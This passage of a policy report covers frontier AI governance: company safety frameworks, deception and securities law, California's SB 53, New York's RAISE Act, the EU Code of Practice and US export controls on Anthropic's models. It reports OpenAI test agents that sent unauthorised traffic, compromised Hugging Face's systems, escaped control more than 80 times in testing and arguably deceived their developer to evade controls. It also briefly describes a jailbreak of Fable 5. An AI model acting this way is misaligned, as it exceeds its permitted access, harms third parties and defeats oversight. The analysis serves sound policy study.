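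An earlier episode raises the same doubt on a smaller scale. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of its policy in a handful of cases. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area it had not designed the tests to leave the safety margin that the policy described. It judged the risk to be minimal in every case. Its new policy then allowed more time between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic disclosed more than the law required at the time, and it may well have been right about the risk. But it found the breaches, assessed them and rewrote the rules without needing anyone else's agreement.

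### What the two Astra decisions tell us

OpenAI's decisions in late summer are better evidence for self-regulation, because they show that companies in a race sometimes hold back without being ordered to. OpenAI publicised the possible Critical rating before it had to sell the model to anyone, and it later gave up the revenue from GPT-6.1 Astra.

The decision on GPT-6 Astra also shows how little an outsider could check. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development, whether or not a release is planned, so the uncertainty that OpenAI announced on 7 August concerned its own continuing work as well as its customers. It released the model with restrictions less than four weeks later. Stelling and colleagues had found that the framework describes security measures in detail only for the High level, not for Critical. Outsiders could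 see that OpenAI had added protections, but they had no earlier standard for judging whether those protections were enough.

OpenAI relied on judgement for GPT-6.1 Astra where its rules did not cover the situation. This worked, as far as outsiders can tell, but it does not show what OpenAI would have done if a competitor had released a similar model that week. The public learned the reasons because a company official chose to explain them. A written rule would have been most useful if less cautious managers had received the same test results.

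### A public register of decisions

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep developers' flexibility while making it harder for them to change their account of past decisions. A laboratory would record each important decision before acting on it. The entry would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and who decided. It would also record whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision and, later, what happened. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible and said whether anyone had objected. An independent supervisor would hold the evidence and the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without risking a career.

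The register would cover releases and earlier choices, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its test agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July, after the agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. With a register, someone would have had to sign the decision to continue in May. Nobody can know whether that would have changed the decision, since the engineers did not yet understand the traffic.

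Rosenbacke and colleagues started with this because a single company can do it without slowing down or revealing how its models work. They admit that a record makes someone answer for a decision but has little effect unless a bad answer has consequences. A company might also log an objection only after it had decided. If people feared personal blame too much, they would choose whatever was easiest to defend, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. To avoid this, reviewers would judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

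The proposal is based on comparisons with other institutions and has not been tried. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The supervisor who would read the full entries does not exist yet, so at first only the company would see the most revealing part of the register. Even a short public summary would still help, because a company that had named a decision-maker and an objection on 2 September could not easily claim in October that nobody had raised a concern.

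### When the law holds a company to its own promise

A voluntary framework can have legal consequences, most directly under laws against deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

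If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for help with biological weapons before release, but skips the test on one, it has made a false statement of fact that a bank or hospital choosing between models might well care about. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" is much harder to prove false. The developer could argue that ordinary customers never read its framework, but a California case against Nike suggests that this may not protect it. In 2002 the state's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in the suppliers' factories that made its products could count as commercial speech, which allowed a false-advertising claim to proceed. Some of those statements had appeared in letters to newspapers and universities.

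Deception law usually lets a company change a promise for the future if it does so openly. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. A framework has no obvious equivalent to that previously collected information. Anthropic published its rewrite and logged the change, so the rewrite alone would be a weak basis for a deception case. The case would be much stronger against a company that secretly stopped following its framework while leaving it on its website.

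Even a successful FTC case may come too late. A first case often ends in an order to stop the deception, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. Breaking such an order can be expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of an earlier privacy order. People cannot sue under the FTC Act, though many state laws let consumers or state attorneys general bring similar claims.

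Under securities law, a company that sells shares, publicly or privately, may not mislead buyers about important facts. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on statements of general ideals. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it, because the court considered the code aspirational. A specific statement that a safety committee had approved a model would be riskier for a developer. The risk rises when a company goes public, since it can then be liable for an important misstatement in its registration documents even if it didn't intend to deceive. Rosenbacke and colleagues noted in October that Anthropic was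 preparing to list its shares.

A framework on a website is not normally a contract with its readers. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge to pause could argue that they had reasonably relied on it, but the company would reply that it had always called the policy a living document. A large customer could get firmer protection by writing the framework, as it stood at signing, into its purchase contract. If the developer then broke the framework, the customer could end the contract or claim damages. People outside the contract, including those a dangerous model might harm, usually could not sue to enforce it.

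Competing developers could also sign a contract that lets an outsider stop a training run or a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that it take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that the first to sign would not be bound alone. This would address the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its pledge. But a developer that stood to lose years of work could still withdraw or move the work elsewhere, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products could raise antitrust questions.

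### What follows if a company breaks the White House Accord?

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord, an agreement with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord creates no legal duty to comply. On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates.

CNA (2026) reported that by 31 December each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to check the safety of its models. By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

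These dates make the Accord easier to check than most company frameworks. Anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet the deadline for standards with weak ones, and the reported milestones don't cover what the auditor must be allowed to see or what happens if it finds a problem.

According to CNA, the White House statement included no penalty for missing a date. A company that misses one may face public criticism, and officials could become less willing to buy from it or help it, but an outsider could not ask a court to enforce the Accord. Making a false announcement is riskier for a company than saying nothing. If it said that an auditor was monitoring its models when none was, the FTC could treat this as deception and investors might have a fraud claim. If the FTC did not want to act against companies that had signed an agreement with the president,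 a state attorney general could still bring a case under state law.

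## What happens when the law requires a procedure but the developer writes it?

Unlike the White House Accord, laws in California, New York and the European Union bind developers, but they leave most of the procedure to the company. A developer must write down how it assesses and controls severe risks, show that plan to the public or a regulator, and then follow it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this approach its name and worked out when it makes sense.

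Rules can be classified by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology standard tells the firm what equipment or method to use. A performance standard sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to look for hazards, decide how to control them, train its staff and check whether the controls work. For a frontier model, an order to run a named virology test would be a technology standard, and a limit on how often the model may give usable help with a weapon would be a performance standard. An order to define a threshold and explain how the company tests for it is management-based.

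Coglianese and Lazer think the case for requiring firms to write their own procedures is strongest where the government can't easily measure the outcome and no single method suits every firm. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, as METR's trouble with estimating a time horizon showed. It's less clear that it meets the second, since the leading developers train their models in fairly similar ways. But they also count change over time under the second condition, and a method that suits every developer now may be unsuitable within a year.

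A firm may know far more than the regulator about its own risks and still have no reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit. The success of a law that lets firms write their own procedures therefore depends on whether the regulator can tell a serious plan from a poor one and find out if the firm follows it. Older laws differ on both points. Massachusetts made heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan, but the firm could keep the plan confidential and didn't have to carry it out. Under a 1996 federal rule, a meat plant must identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each and record whether it stays within them. Inspectors don't approve the plan in advance, but they can read the records and take their own samples.

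### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the most duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds, and Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires audits.

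A large developer in California must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reviews its tests and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The statute does not set the thresholds or name any tests. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for developers' staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) point out that the company's own commitments then become legally binding.

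The developer may change the framework, but it must publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. This is a much weaker restraint than the rule in Accardi, which required the change to be published first. A California developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons three weeks later.

Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the hypothetical case of the two biology tests, the company would have to disclose that an outsider had tested the model. It probably could not publish only its own lower score and imply that the tests agreed, but the statute would not specify which test to rely on or require the company to wait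 for the better safeguards.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security, as long as they keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. This is one of the few legal duties that apply before a model is released.

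New York's version is stricter in several respects. Kodama and Chen note that its frameworks must be more detailed and that developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. According to a guide in the National Law Review, the 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

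By November 2026, New York had opened a registration portal, and the Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office that administers the Act, had told large developers to register by 1 January. Under its guidance, the summaries on internal use are due 30 days after each quarter ends. A developer must renew its registration every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the registered information changes materially. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. On 17 November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to the National Law Review.

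The two states also differ in who can write further rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier version of the bill would have let California's Attorney General make regulations, but the final text instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature. If California's definitions go out of date, lawmakers generally have to pass another bill. New York's office can make regulations under its Act, which should be faster than passing a bill, though affected companies could challenge them in court.

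| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Fullest duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | All providers of covered models |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
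| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can add detail | The Legislature | The state office | The Commission, partly through new codes |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large, and a far smaller share of the market leaders' revenue. A developer with several violations could owe more, and a finding that it broke a safety promise might hurt it more than the fine. Still, a company that expected to earn several million dollars a day from a new model would not delay it because of the penalty alone.

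### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places four main duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. A Code of Practice supplies that detail, and following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies.

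The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Independent experts chaired the working groups, and around 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. This resembled notice and comment, but was much faster than the process for the particle standard in the United States, which took three years. A familiar weakness was that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, which some campaigners complained gave the companies more influence than everyone else. The chairs probably needed to hear from the few people who had run such tests, but the public could not easily see which changes resulted from the workshops.

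The signatories of the Code's safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's warning that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

The Code comes closer than either state law to requiring the written memo that the Chenery cases suggest. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Model Report, which must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. In the invented case, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why a model with conflicting results still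 had enough safety margin.

A company does not have to give the AI Office the report until release. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report first, it may take up to 15 more working days to complete the full one. The Office does not approve the release. The public may get only a summary, with sensitive details removed.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation of most new models, with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. Kodama and Chen report that the Code recommends at least 20 working days of access before release. SecureBio took 15 working days from receiving GPT-6.2 Astra to delivering its final report. This suggests that a firm 20-day minimum would change how some developers schedule their launches. It doesn't establish a breach, since the figure is a recommendation and other evaluators may have had longer.

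The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice. These powers address much of Coglianese and Lazer's concern, because an official who doubts a plan can test the model instead of relying on the developer's account. But the AI Office needs staff who can run those tests, and the few people who can are also valuable to developers.

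### Do mandatory plans change behaviour?

No one has yet measured how these laws affect the safety of AI models. Some evidence comes from older fields, where researchers have had more firms to compare and harms they could count.

The economist Lori Bennear (2007) studied state laws that require factories to plan how they will reduce toxic pollution, including the Massachusetts law. Fourteen states had adopted such laws by the end of the 1990s. She used a federal register covering about 31,000 plants to compare changes in toxic releases in those states with changes elsewhere. Releases fell by nearly 30% more where planning was mandatory. The effect faded after about six years.

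This is encouraging, particularly because several of these laws did not force firms to carry out their plans. Looking for savings apparently led some managers to find them. The effect may have faded because the plants soon used up their cheap options, or because planning became a routine that nobody took seriously. The decline may also be overstated, because plants report their own releases and can stop reporting a chemical once they use little enough of it. In a later paper on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline there might come from plants that had dropped below the reporting limit. The comparison with AI is weaker still on motives, because using fewer chemicals often saves a factory money, whereas delaying a model almost always costs its developer money.

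Food safety offers a more direct measure of harm. Before the 1996 meat rule, a federal survey found salmonella on about 20% of chicken carcasses. In the first year of testing at large plants under the rule, the figure was about 11%, but by 2005 it had risen to around 16%. The sampling was not designed to track national trends, and the rule also introduced limits on salmonella, so the early improvement can't all be attributed to the companies' plans. The Department of Agriculture could require a company to write a plan, but it had trouble enforcing the limits when the plan didn't work. When a Texas beef grinder failed its salmonella tests three times, the department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the department could not do this on the test results alone, partly because the bacteria might have arrived in the meat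 that the grinder bought.

Accidents at chemical plants and refineries are closer to the AI case, because the worst ones are rare and severe. After the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required firms that use dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, certify them every year and audit their compliance every three years. This rule covered BP's Texas City refinery when an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had known about many of the refinery's weaknesses from its own audits and had not corrected them. It also found that OSHA had carried out only nine planned inspections of the most thorough kind in the previous ten years, none at a refinery. One accident can't show whether the rule prevented others, but BP had completed much of the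 required procedure without fixing the problems it found.

Researchers have tried to explain why some firms treat such plans as paperwork. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009) interviewed people at several sites of an Australian mining company. Head office had given all the mines much the same safety system, but where workers and middle managers distrusted head office, they filled in the forms and carried on as before. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) found that US industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law were more likely to do so if regulators watched them closely. The mining finding may not apply to a software company whose staff worry about the product more than its managers do. The second finding is more likely to apply, and it counts against laws that rely on a company's plan without providing for inspections.

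### The first year in California

The supporters of SB 53 did not expect it to settle how developers should test their models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way for lawmakers to act before it is too late without locking in poor rules. SB 53 lets developers design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules. Several of the report's contributors have since taken jobs at developers or in government, including one writer now at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

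The public has seen little of that evidence so far. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish its first annual incident report in 2027, with the incidents combined and anonymised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The quarterly summaries on internal use go only to the state.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has followed its own framework. OpenAI had classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that releasing the model without them broke SB 53. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI had written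 the disputed text and could rewrite it. A court might interpret an unclear promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, but SB 53 does not require this.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this kind of trouble. The advocacy group complained that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

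The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harder test. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had raised the alarm. It is unclear whether SB 53 obliged OpenAI to report it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the law covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. OpenAI's agents arguably did that, but the behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute that for months, which would make the 15-day reporting deadline of little use.

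On 16 November the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI objected, in a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

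No court has yet tested these allegations. But if the state had to use subpoenas to learn how often a developer lost control of its agents, the disclosures under SB 53 had not given it that information. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, although the older law lets him count many violations and ask a judge to order better monitoring.

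### Regulating the company or the model

The agents that attacked Hugging Face included one running on a model that OpenAI had not released. A rule that takes effect at release would not have covered that model. Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan had argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, that frontier rules should apply based on a company's characteristics rather than on whether one of its models passes a technical threshold. They suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger, perhaps $1 billion.

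They give two main reasons for regulating the company rather than individual models. First, compute thresholds become outdated, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less training, and a model can also improve by using more computing power when it answers. Second, much of the danger arises from what happens inside a company, such as weak security or careless internal use, which testing a finished model won't reveal. Regulating the company also spares small firms and universities without anyone having to classify each of their models.

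A spending threshold has gaps too. A small company could build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by adapting a larger one whose weights are public. A large company could split its research among affiliates, unless the law counted them together. SB 53 already combines both approaches, using compute to decide who is a frontier developer and revenue to decide who has the fullest duties. The framework it requires covers the whole company, including internal use. Because SB 53 already covered OpenAI, its trigger was a smaller weakness in the Hugging Face attack than the state's lack of a routine way to check how OpenAI ran its tests.

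### Do these laws merely ratify what developers already do?

SB 53 requires developers to address topics that most company frameworks already discussed before the law took effect, but it doesn't require them to handle any of those topics well. A developer with a middling score in SaferAI's study could satisfy much of the statute by describing its existing practices more clearly. It might even do best to promise less, because the state can fine it for breaking a commitment but not for leaving one out. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

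The usual reply is that making a voluntary practice mandatory is itself a considerable change. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into something the state can monitor and enforce. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

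xAI's conduct in 2025 is a good way to test both positions. Releasing a model without a report, as it did with Grok 4, would now break California law. The law also prevents a company from quietly abandoning its framework when money runs short or a new chief executive loses interest, and it protects employees who report violations. On the other hand, xAI's decision to drop specific capability thresholds from its final framework would probably still be legal, as long as the framework described some approach to thresholds. Anthropic could likewise make the same changes to its pledge to pause, provided it published its reasons within 30 days.

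The ratification objection therefore seems right about the content of the procedures and mostly wrong about their reliability. SB 53 does little to improve the best developers' tests, but it makes the least careful developers publish something and gives the state a legal claim against them if they lie about it. It also created duties that few companies had taken on voluntarily, most importantly reporting incidents and internal use to the state. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the law for nearly the opposite reason. According to the Los Angeles Times, it complained that developers would spend much time and money on hypothetical risks. That worry was reasonable in September 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to call loss of control hypothetical.

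### California considers writing more of the procedure itself

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. In September 2026, after the attacks, he ordered state agencies to reconsider similar measures, and they published their recommendations in November. The central recommendation, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

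CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives more detail. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours and report more kinds of incidents. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and show that they can shut down a model in an emergency. The state would license auditors and might also assign them, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones. Contractors and former employees would gain the protection that SB 53 gives to some current staff.

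Some of these changes would fix specific failures of the past year. A broader definition of an incident would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and a 48-hour deadline would have gotten officials a report in time to warn other targets. But the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until days after the attack. The requirement for outside checks during development matters more here, because a shorter deadline does not help when a company isn't monitoring its agents.

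The shutdown power has attracted the most attention. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works. These limits should make the power easier to defend in court. But an emergency power would rarely help with an ordinary release decision, where two tests disagree and nothing has gone wrong yet.

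State baseline standards would change more of those decisions. They could specify how a developer must handle conflicting results, how much time testers get and what safety margin the developer must keep. California would then need to know enough to write those rules, a difficulty that led lawmakers to choose management-based regulation. Under part of the proposed solution, the state would set broad standards and licensed verifiers would turn them into tests, which they could update faster than the Legislature could amend a statute.

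None of this is law yet. Legislators returned to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign any bill. For now, developers in California choose their own thresholds, and the state can hold them only to the thresholds they wrote.

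## What happened when the US government reviewed releases without published rules?

In June 2026, the federal government used export-control law and a private letter to one company to do something close to an emergency shutdown of a model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. In California, an emergency power to shut down a model was still a proposal in December 2026.

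### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 followed two months of worry about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to write classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

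Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving early access to "trusted partners" that the two would choose together. Many summaries describe the 30 days as the wait before public release, but that wait could be longer.

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define "covered frontier model", and that a voluntary review does not cover developers that decline to take part.

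### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was for the public, while Mythos 5 was for government bodies and selected companies.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people lost a commercial product.

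PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick had also threatened criminal charges. Under the U.S. Code (2021), someone who wilfully breaks an export order can go to prison for up to 20 years. The civil fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce had counted each wrongly admitted user as a violation, Anthropic could have faced $300 million in fines for 1,000 users.

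Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had told the company verbally about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could also find.

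The government's supporters described the events differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a partner both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

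The two sides therefore disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and perhaps also about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix it. Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to withdraw the model. Outsiders could not settle either point because the government published no evidence. They could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, when officials had first raised the problem, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. An ordinary agency decision would have answered most of these questions when it came out.

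On 26 June Lutnick eased the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees. He cited "significant progress" and was satisfied that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios could not find out what Anthropic had changed. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

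The government lifted the restrictions in an odd order, since Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards. The order makes more sense if the government was worried about who had access, because it could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos but lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

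### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" in a post that appears in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

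Nobody has reported a letter ordering OpenAI to do any of this, and an executive order could not have created that duty on its own. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI also wanted a working relationship with the government and said the preview was the best route to a wider release.

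Better evidence came from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), at a House hearing in July. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that developers now knew his bureau could restrict the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. A developer could still decline the review, but would have to take his remark into account.

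### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

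By September, groups on the left and right were jointly asking the government to publish the rules. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers may need the rules most, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A large company can ask its government contacts whether its next model is likely to need a review, while a small one might find out only after announcing a launch date.

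The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It is probably still unpublished, since Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a 30 October survey, covers the White House Accord and a new federal task force but mentions no publication. The task force is due to report on AI's risks within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so federal policy may change again in early 2027.

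### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters are private and often precede a public rule. It found nothing unusual about the use of such a letter, but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

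Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a published regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order also covered citizens of every other country. Commerce could defend this by arguing that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account from somewhere else. But the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

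The other ground was a statute on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. 4817. According to FindLaw's copy of the text, it lets Commerce impose interim controls by telling a person that they need a licence. But it allows controls only on technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must "include a notice and comment period". No such process for the two models is publicly known, and the members of Congress asked Lutnick whether there had been one. If there was none, Commerce would have to argue that interim controls can come before identification. That reading would make the power more useful in an emergency, but it is hard to reconcile with the statute's wording.

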